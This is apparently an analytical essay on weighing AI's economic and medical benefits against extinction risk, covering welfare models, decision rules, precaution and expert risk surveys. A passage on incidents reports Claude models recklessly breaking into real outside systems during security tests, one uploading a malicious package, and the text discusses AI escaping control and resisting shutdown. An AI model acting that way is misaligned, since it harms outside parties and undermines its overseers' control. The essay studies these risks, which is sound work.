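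Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so a year of life is never worth less than zero. But their list of ways AI could go wrong includes people suffering, physically or mentally, in a dystopian world under AI rule. In their welfare calculations, such a life can be worth very little but can't be worse than death.

Jones's formula would give very different results without this floor. When γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The value turns negative below a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and clearly value their lives, so the formula isn't reliable at such low incomes. But the value it gives falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, which is what the dismal theorem requires. The theorem doesn't apply to Jones's results because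 AI in his model never leaves anyone alive but poorer.

Even a finitely bad outcome can greatly lower the acceptable risk if it is worse than death. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a risk of extinction of up to 7.1% is worth taking in return for infinite consumption. If the typical catastrophe were instead a lasting tyranny as bad as the infinite boom is good, the limit would be 3.6%. If it were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both tyrannies are hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much worse than death a future could be.

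Fear of terrible futures can also weaken the case for preventing extinction, since a humanity that survives might suffer enormously. Some writers argue that people who choose for future generations should be cautious on their behalf, and that this makes survival less attractive. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* disputes this, arguing that no known way of combining people's interests both fits a plausible ideal of respect for their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when a choice affects how many people will exist. Preventing extinction and preventing lasting misery are therefore separate aims, and a policy that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

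### When everyone dies at once

Suppose humanity must choose between certain death for a random tenth of its 8 billion people and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each option causes 800 million deaths on average and gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones's models rank the two options as equal. Bostrom's model likewise treats the certain death of 97% of people as equal to a 97% risk of extinction. Jones grants that many people feel the two kinds of risk should not count equally, and says this could justify accepting less risk from AI.

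Fear of losing one's own family doesn't explain why a 10% chance of extinction seems worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. If a random tenth of people die, a family of five has a 41% chance of losing at least one member. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone dies, the family's chance of losing anyone is only 10%. Someone who cared only about avoiding bereavement would therefore prefer the risk of extinction. The greater fear of extinction must come from concern for what outlasts individuals, such as descendants, communities and unfinished work.

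Evolution may have made people sensitive to the difference between independent and shared risks. Imagine a population in which each individual is equally likely to leave two offspring or half an offspring on average. If each individual's luck is independent, the population grows by 25% a generation and is 87 times as large after 20 generations. If everyone has the same luck, the population doubles in good generations and halves in bad ones, so after ten of each it is back to its original size, even though the expected number of offspring per individual is the same in both cases. According to the economists Heller and Nehama, a population grows fastest in the long run when its members judge independent risks by the average outcome and shared risks by the average of the outcome's logarithm. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no number of good generations can make up for a single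 one in which everyone dies.

Growiec and Prettner cite a 2010 paper in which Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson conclude that evolution should make individuals more averse to shared risks than to independent ones. Robson and Samuelson (2019) later found exceptions. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, they show that shared risk in the fertility of the young can speed up population growth, while the same kind of risk among the old slows it down. These exceptions don't apply to a danger that could kill everyone, regardless of age.

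However, an attitude isn't wise just because it evolved. Natural selection favors the spread of genes, which few people regard as the purpose of their lives. The argument shows why the instinct would exist and that it is probably more than confusion about statistics, but not how much weight it deserves.

Growiec and Prettner explain the difference in terms of insurance. Having children partly protects what parents care about against the parents' own deaths, but not against extinction. Suppose people die at a rate of 1% a year and the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year. A selfish person can expect about 91 more years, because either event would end that person's life. A family that replaces each member who dies can expect to last 1,000 years. If the chance of extinction rises to 1.1% a year, the selfish person's expected future falls by about half, to 48 years, while the family's falls by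 91%, to 91 years. Children protect a parent's genes less well, because each child carries only half of them.

Growiec and Prettner, in their work on catastrophe probabilities, suggest representing any extra aversion to extinction as a higher discount rate. A higher rate captures very little of that aversion. In their preferred case, raising it from 3% to 5% lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 0.280% to 0.278%.

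A more direct method is to count extinction as an additional loss beyond the individual deaths. If that loss is as large as the value of the lives themselves, Jones's limit for γ = 2 and 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. Bostrom's limit falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%, because his model assumes 1,400 years of life for each survivor. So the difference between shared and independent deaths matters most when the expected benefits of AI are moderate. When the benefits are as large as Bostrom's, the penalty must be much larger to change the decision.

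### Why a large promise is also a warning

Jones's calculations vary the benefits and dangers of AI separately, but he points out that the two are correlated. An AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. The ability to invent medicines, run companies and plan years ahead would be just as useful to an AI with harmful goals, or to a person who wanted to use the AI for harm.

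Suppose an AI is equally likely to be modest or powerful. A modest AI is worth 10 if it goes well and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A powerful one is worth 100 if it goes well and has a 10% chance. A catastrophe has a value of −1,000. The expected value of building the AI is about −0.5. Combining the average gain of 55 with the average risk of 5.05% gives about +1.7 instead, because that calculation leaves out the fact that the larger gain comes with the larger risk. If tests then show that the AI is powerful, the gain from success rises from an average of 55 to 100, but the expected value of building it falls to −10, so evidence of larger benefits can be a reason not to build it.

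The same thing can happen with Jones's rule for how long to run a risky AI, which depends on the ratio of growth to yearly extinction risk. If a more capable AI doubles both, the total risk worth accepting stays the same, but society reaches it in half the time. If the AI raises growth from 10% to 20% a year but extinction risk from 1% to 4%, society should not run it at all, because the highest yearly risk worth taking at 20% growth is about 3.3%.

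The correlation also makes some combinations of views hard to defend. A person who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology has good reason to expect little danger from it, but should not also expect it to end ageing or multiply the world's wealth. An AI that could do those things would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

But danger depends on more than capability. A program that only designs proteins might bring large medical benefits without being able to pursue goals of its own. Two equally capable systems can also differ in how well their developers have tested and contained them. A promise of large benefits is therefore some evidence of danger, and stronger evidence when the benefits depend on giving the AI broad freedom to act. Growiec and Prettner's growth explosion, which requires humans to hand over control permanently, is an extreme example.

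A powerful AI could also reduce other threats to humanity, for instance by designing vaccines. Growiec and Prettner note that it could just as well increase them by designing pathogens, and that nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger. They expect either effect to be small compared with the danger from a misaligned AI.

### Rules that do not need probabilities

Some decision theorists think people should stop relying on averages when they can't justify the probabilities behind them. Suppose that going ahead with an advanced AI is worth +100 if it is benign and −1,000 if it is not, and that holding back is worth 0. Going ahead has the higher expected value when

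100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p > 0,

which means that the catastrophe probability p must be below 9.1%. That is little help to people whose estimates of p range from 1% to 50%.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result of going ahead is −1,000 and the worst result of holding back is 0, so maximin favours holding back. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse the result is than the best available in hindsight. Going ahead with a dangerous AI causes a regret of 1,000, while giving up a benign one causes a regret of only 100, so this rule also favours holding back.

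In a third possible case, AI is benign and a pandemic is coming that only AI could stop. Going ahead is again worth +100, but holding back is worth −1,000. The table compares the three rules with and without this case.

| Rule | AI is benign or dangerous | A pandemic that only AI could stop is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Go ahead if p is below 9.1% | Go ahead if p is below 13.6%, when such a pandemic has a 5% chance |
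| Maximin | Hold back | No answer, because the worst result is −1,000 either way |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Go ahead, because the largest regret is 1,000, against 1,100 for holding back |

If the pandemic would kill everyone whether or not people built AI, maximin would still not settle the choice, but minimax regret would again favour restraint. The result therefore depends on which disasters people include and what they think AI could do about them.

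Maximin and minimax regret don't depend on how likely the pandemic is, so a one-in-a-billion chance affects the choice as much as a 50% chance would. In practice, someone using these rules has to decide which possibilities are realistic enough to include, which is itself a rough judgement of probability. The rules work best when one option clearly has an acceptable worst case, but each side of the AI debate denies that the option it opposes has one.

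*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, recommends looking for actions that do reasonably well across many possible futures, such as building government expertise, improving tests of AI systems and developing ways to track what those systems can do. These measures are sensible under almost any view of the risk. They don't settle whether to launch a particular system, though good tests would make that decision easier.

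### What precaution can and cannot require

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn caution under uncertainty into policy. In its weak form, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. Governments adopted a version limited to cost-effective measures in the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Few people object to the weak form, and it fits easily with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It requires governments to take uncertain dangers into account but doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

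The strong form of the principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. Nobody can currently show this for superintelligence, so the strong form would rule out launching it.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because doing nothing and regulating both carry risks of serious harm. Nobody can show that a ban on advanced AI is safe, for example, because it might let people die of diseases that AI could have cured, leave humanity more exposed to other disasters, or move development to less careful countries. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

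This objection defeats the strong form as a general rule, but some defenders apply that form only to ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 for keeping the principle for threats that could spread across the world and destroy it irreversibly. Repeated gambles show why ruin might need a special rule. Suppose each new technology has a 90% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 10% chance of ending it. The average result of one gamble is 1.8 times the present value, so anyone who maximises expected value will keep accepting. After 50 gambles, the average outcome is nearly 6 trillion times as good as the present, but there is a 99.5% chance that humanity is extinct.

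A limit on ruin would block that sequence. It would also answer part of Sunstein's objection, because many people die when a cure is delayed, but humanity survives and can still find the cure later. Each death is irreversible for the person who dies, though, so this reply is convincing only to someone who values humanity's survival in addition to the survival of individuals. When harm is irreversible, waiting can also have option value, but only if people learn something while they wait.

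In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set out narrower conditions for using maximin. He thinks it is reasonable when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. The threats must also be realistic. With superintelligence, the probabilities are plausibly unreliable and some of the possible outcomes unacceptable. But the condition about gains fits a healthy person in a rich country much better than someone with a fatal illness, because holding back guarantees the ill person nothing worth having. Whether Gardiner's conditions support caution therefore depends on whose interests should guide the decision.

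They also give no clear answer if holding back carries its own risk of extinction. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity while people wait, both choices risk ruin, and the only way to choose is to compare the two risks. The principle then leads to the same comparison as Binder's rule, which weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. The principle is most useful against a hasty launch, when a short delay would add very little risk from other sources.

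### Whether tiny probabilities can justify any cost

The opposite complaint is that people who worry about catastrophes can justify any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster, without showing that it is at all likely. For example, if the future could contain 10^52 lives, then a 1-in-10^40 chance of losing it outweighs the certain death of everyone now alive by more than a hundred to one in expected lives lost.

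Sarma and colleagues describe a more practical version. People often argue that society should prepare for the early arrival of powerful AI because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Taken to an extreme, this argument would justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. It also obscures harms that are hard to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, obstacles to defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody ever begins, whose lost inventions can't be counted.

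The usual reply is that people's probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Of the nine estimates that Growiec and Prettner list, seven are 10% or more, and only one is below 0.1%. However reliable these estimates are, a 10% risk is high enough to reject the gamble worth +100 or −1,000, and it exceeds Jones's limits for γ = 2 when AI brings only wealth. Neither calculation depends on an infinite loss or a vast number of future people.

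Someone who insists that the risk is tiny has to be very sure of it. If a person is 99% confident in an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion, but would put it at 10% if the argument were wrong, the overall risk is about 0.1%. The same method can make almost any imaginary danger look serious, so the 10% has to come from evidence about what would happen if the argument failed, and should not just be a number chosen to represent doubt.

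A large danger doesn't make every precaution worthwhile, because a precaution can reduce the danger by only a tiny amount. As long as the value of life is finite, such a reduction can justify only a limited cost. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 per person. A law that costs each person $1,000 would have to reduce their risk of death by at least 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile.

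Growiec and Prettner's results also show that the justified sacrifice shrinks quickly as the probability of extinction falls. Their calculation starts after an AI takeover and assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ = 1, people would give up about 25% of their consumption to remove this combined risk of about 2%. To remove a one-time risk of 0.01%, they would give up only about 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner write that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year even at the very low risk estimated by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which they report as below 0.01%, but the risk in their calculation is some 200 times that figure.

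Nordhaus's earthquake test helps show when tiny probabilities are a problem. If only living people count and nothing is worse than death, ignoring all risks below one in a million would hardly change any decision about AI. If 10^52 future lives count in full, lowering the cutoff always adds more speculative dangers that could outweigh all those already counted. The objection about tiny probabilities is therefore strong against arguments that depend on astronomical numbers, but it has little force against the view that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive.

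## How well the benefits and dangers can be estimated

The claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and so are claims about benefits such as 1,400-year lives or growth of 10% a year. Both are forecasts of something that has never happened, so it would be unfair to demand strong evidence for one but not the other.

### What the benefit forecasts assume

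Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that once AI systems are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Acemoglu reached a very different result the same year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. About 20% of the work in the American economy is exposed to AI, and he assumes that companies could profitably automate 23% of that within a decade, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by about 14%, the saving is 0.66%.

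Acemoglu's estimate is low because of its inputs. If AI could profitably take over half of all work and halve its cost, multiplying the share of work by the savings, as he does, would give a gain of 25%, although this method is reliable only for small changes. Acemoglu took his cost savings from early experiments with AI assistants. He also left out new scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. Amodei's case rests entirely on such discoveries.

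Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI can do nearly all work. An economy could then use part of its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output and new ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), consider growth of around 30% a year plausible under those conditions, but say high confidence is unwarranted. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), similarly attribute the gap between high and low forecasts to whether forecasters expect AGI. AI researchers do, while most economists do not and consider only what recent models can do.

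Even AGI would leave the question open, though, because some work may stay slow even when AI makes intellectual work cheap. Suppose AI did nine tenths of all work instantly, and people still had to do the rest at their old pace. Once everyone had moved into the remaining tenth, output would be ten times as high and could rise no further. At 30% growth a year, output would reach that limit in about nine years.

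Clinical trials are the most important example of a bottleneck in medicine. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test, instant discovery would shorten the wait for it by only a third. But AI could also find ten times as many drugs, and if there were enough patients and clinics to test them all at once, ten times as many would reach patients each year after the first eight years. So trials delay the start of a medical boom, but limit its speed only if hospitals can't run many more of them. Amodei accepts that trials take time, but expects them to go faster for drugs that work very well, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines. That is less likely for treatments against ageing, whose main effect may take decades to measure.

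The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if AI's abilities improve quickly, its economic effects will take decades, because companies almost everywhere will have to reorganise and people will have to learn when they can rely on it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to redesign them.

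The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to forecast the benefits by asking what would follow if AI reached given levels of ability. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions. In one scenario, "rapid progress", AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the survey of June and July 2026, reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 in that scenario, against 85 if progress is slow. Life expectancy was 79 in 2023, so reaching 95 would mean a gain of 16 years in 77, only slightly faster than the gain of 13 years over the previous 77.

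In the same scenario, the median expert expects rich countries to grow by 5% a year in 2050, and sees only a one-in-ten chance of the 10% or more that Jones assumes. With 5% growth, Jones's rule means stopping the AI if the yearly extinction risk is above about 0.8%, half the limit with 10% growth. The experts also expect people's satisfaction with their lives to barely change, so their forecasts give little support to calculations in which life becomes twice as good.

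These experts therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about bottlenecks. Many of them doubted that new treatments would do much about tuberculosis, HIV and malaria where health systems are poor, although they expected rapid progress to prevent about 1.1 million deaths a year from those diseases by 2050. Their view is only weak evidence against Amodei's, because few of them are likely to be specialists in ageing, and anyone who forecasts by extending a trend will miss a break in it.

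### Checking the forecasts against 2026

AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected. In LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A month earlier, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems computers can't solve quickly.

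METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, judging length by the time a skilled human would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It also reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. O'Neill and colleagues had used data up to 2025, in which such lengths doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

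These results undermine any forecast based on AI staying at its 2023 level, including Acemoglu's. They also make it more credible that AI could find good drugs or a better theory of ageing. But while a computer can check a proof, a drug has to be tested in patients, and one that AI designed in 2026 would probably still be in trials around 2030. The proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can have important new ideas, but almost no evidence of how quickly medicine can use them.

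Companies have changed much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That fits the view of AI as a normal technology and counts against the expectation of a general boom by now.

A flat share does not show that the benefits are small, because it would stay at 37% even if the same companies gained ten times as much. Competition can also pass the gains on to customers. The LEAP experts estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, a benefit that would not appear in anyone's profits. A flat share is also weak evidence about what happens if AI becomes able to do whole jobs, because companies would then have less to reorganise around their human staff.

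An older forecasting exercise suggests which mistakes to expect. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions that have since been settled. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the true figure was 10,000.

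Someone who repeated both mistakes today would underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate how fast its inventions will spread. A few questions can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to take the mathematical results as a sign that cures are close.

### What surveys of catastrophe measure

The LEAP panel forecast the dangers a few weeks before the benefits, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes one at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow. So the same panel expects rapid progress to give Americans ten more years of life by 2100 and to raise the risk of a catastrophe by eight percentage points.

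Other surveys use very different definitions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025, in three rounds so that the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. The 18 figures also shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes. The risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

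The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, before most of the progress just described. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
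|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Expert panel of Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at any time | 5% |
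| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

Medians don't show how much people within each group disagree. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

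Superforecasters also take the danger seriously. In the 2026 LEAP survey, their median chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. They seem to doubt that an AI disaster would go as far as extinction. That is a narrower disagreement than one over whether AI is dangerous at all, and it may be easier to investigate.

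Small changes in wording can also change the estimates. A randomly chosen group of the 2023 researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control it. The group in the table gave 5% to a broader outcome that includes this one. In another study, the tournament's organisers told some people about very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, notes that only one study has found an effect this large.

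Who chooses to answer may also skew the results. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. The choice of respondents can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.

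Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result. But the estimate probably doesn't draw on much expertise if people who had barely considered the question gave it too.

Asking AI systems for estimates adds little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median answer of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent, since the models probably learned the published estimates during training, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

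Some people who work on AI give much higher estimates than the medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to the same paper. They may know things that outsiders do not, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the reasoning behind the estimates.

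### What incidents add

Incidents, unlike opinion surveys, show how AI systems have behaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

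Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before reading about these incidents, and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their estimate should then rise to 18%, or to 36% if they think the incidents are five times as likely. The four incidents should not be counted as independent, because they came from one company's models in similar tests. Counting each one separately at a ratio of two would wrongly raise the estimate to 64%.

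Nobody knows the ratio. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to act against people's interests, escape control, and then defeat every attempt to stop it. The incidents are evidence about the first two steps, in a mild form, but provide almost no evidence about the last. Careless AI might also cause many small accidents without humanity ever coming close to extinction, and those accidents might make developers more careful.

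They bear much more directly on containment. Bostrom's timing model assumes that a finished system can't cause a catastrophe before launch, while Gan's model treats that period as very dangerous. A model that reached the internet through a setup mistake during a test is a clear example of how Bostrom's assumption could fail, even though nobody was badly hurt.

### Whether unreliable estimates should count

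In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probability estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a well-supported theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. There are no similar events and no such theory for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the estimates guesses, and argue that a government owes people a better explanation than a guess when it restricts their freedom.

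Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can help show whether her risk estimates are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. Under the Brier score, a common method of grading forecasts, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that she was the worse of the two if they answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people do in a tournament, it would take about 80,000, which is still far more than the 38 questions resolved so far.

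The tournament's results support their pessimism. People who did better on the settled questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did worse. The finding also means that the superforecasters' general reputation is not a reason to dismiss the experts' higher estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. But the estimates may also be too low, because forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters, who worried least, underestimated it most. It isn't clear which error is larger.

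Even if an estimate of 10% is unreliable, the true risk may not be small. Grace argues that a government can't avoid guessing, because deciding to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on the size of its benefits and harms. A government that ignored every estimate and let development continue would be acting as though the risk were acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict other people bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't clearly favour developers, who would be exposing everyone else to a danger without asking.

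The largest benefits are also hard to estimate. No one has cured ageing, and no rich economy has grown by 30% a year for a decade. Economic theory can describe how such growth might happen, but it can't be used to determine how much work will stay slow, which is crucial to the estimate. Forecasters have no track record on such questions, and some of the most optimistic forecasts come from people who sell AI.

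More modest forecasts of both benefits and dangers are better grounded. Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can check that forecast in a few years, just as they can check a forecast of malaria deaths. How far to trust a forecast therefore depends more on how extreme it is than on whether it predicts benefit or harm.

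If the benefits of transformative AI turn out smaller than expected, people will find out and can change course, but they can't do so after an extinction. This is a reason to investigate the danger of extinction first, but it isn't evidence for any particular estimate of that danger.

Amodei is also sceptical of confident predictions of doom. Many rely on instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI will have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off whatever its final goal is, since both help with almost any goal. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often a neat story turns out wrong, and how hard it is to predict an AI's behaviour "from first principles".

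Häggström agrees that such arguments do not make disaster inevitable, but complains that Amodei appeals to his own authority. Nobody denies that the real world is complicated. Häggström thinks that if years in the laboratory have taught Amodei why the complications will turn out well for humanity, Amodei should give the reasons.

Häggström has the stronger argument here. Complexity makes predictions less certain, so it should reduce the confidence of someone who is 99% sure of doom and also of someone who is 99.99% sure of safety. Amodei's doubts also apply to his own hopeful forecast for medicine, which is a prediction about systems that nobody had built when he made it. He does give detailed reasons for that forecast, drawn from how biologists have made past discoveries, and Häggström wants the same kind of argument from him about danger.

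### How much the uncertainty matters

Uncertainty is harmless if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. Bostrom's break-even rule can show whether that is true here. This calculation keeps his figure of 40 remaining years without advanced AI, but assumes that rapid progress adds only ten years, the gap between the LEAP experts' two forecasts for 2100. Ten is generous, since many people now alive will die long before 2100. Under these assumptions, rapid progress gives a longer life on average if p, the chance that it kills everyone at the start, is below 1 − 40/50, or 20%. The table applies the rule to estimates from across the range, treating each as the chance that everyone dies.

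| Estimate used for p | Expected years | Better than 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | 49.8 | Yes |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | 47.5 | Yes |
| 10% (median LEAP expert, rapid progress) | 45 | Yes |
| 16.2% (mean of the AI researchers) | 41.9 | Yes |
| 50% (Irving) | 25 | No |
| 70% (upper end of the researchers' middle 90%) | 15 | No |

AI researchers' views extend well past the point at which the decision would reverse. Rapid progress comes out ahead on all the typical answers under this narrow measure, which leaves out future generations and any special aversion to extinction. But the researchers' mean is close to the point of reversal, and a moderate change in opinion would be enough to push it past.

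The size of the benefit is just as important. If bottlenecks kept the gain to two years, the limit would fall from 20% to just under 5%, slightly below the median researcher's estimate. If AI doubled lifespans as Amodei hopes, adding perhaps 75 years, the limit would be 65%. Better evidence about how quickly medicine can use new ideas could therefore change the decision as much as better evidence about extinction, and it would be much easier to get.

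Some choices don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. Gan asks whether developers should take extra computing power for safety from their customers or from research on stronger models. In the baseline case, customers are the better source if they will receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once development is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from research on stronger models. This threshold is the same whether full-speed development has a 25% or a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, presumably because computing power from either source reduces the same danger, so the size of the danger cancels out. People who disagree about the risk could therefore agree on where to get the computing power, provided they all want more safety research.

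Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters estimate how the chance of an event would change under different policies, because a forecast that it has a 20% chance of happening doesn't tell officials whether they can do anything about it. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts a question of this kind, the experts thought that practical, affordable precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, and the chance of one caused by competition between developers from 16.6% to about 7%. The question did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. Still, an estimate of how much a policy would help is more useful to officials than another estimate of the total risk.

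## How governments and companies weigh benefits against risks

People who accept the same forecast can still make opposite decisions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. An institution can rely less on individual judgement by deciding in advance which risks are acceptable.

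### Four tests of acceptable risk

Suppose an AI system carries a 0.05% chance of killing everyone if its developer releases it. Among 8 billion people, that is 4 million expected deaths. If all goes well, the system will prevent 6 million deaths. Rivals' systems already carry a risk of 0.045%, and the new one would bring the total to 0.05%. The table applies four common tests, with a risk ceiling of 0.01% where a test has one.

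| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Is the risk below the ceiling, whatever the benefit? | Stop |
| Cost-benefit | Are the expected gains larger than the expected harms? | Release |
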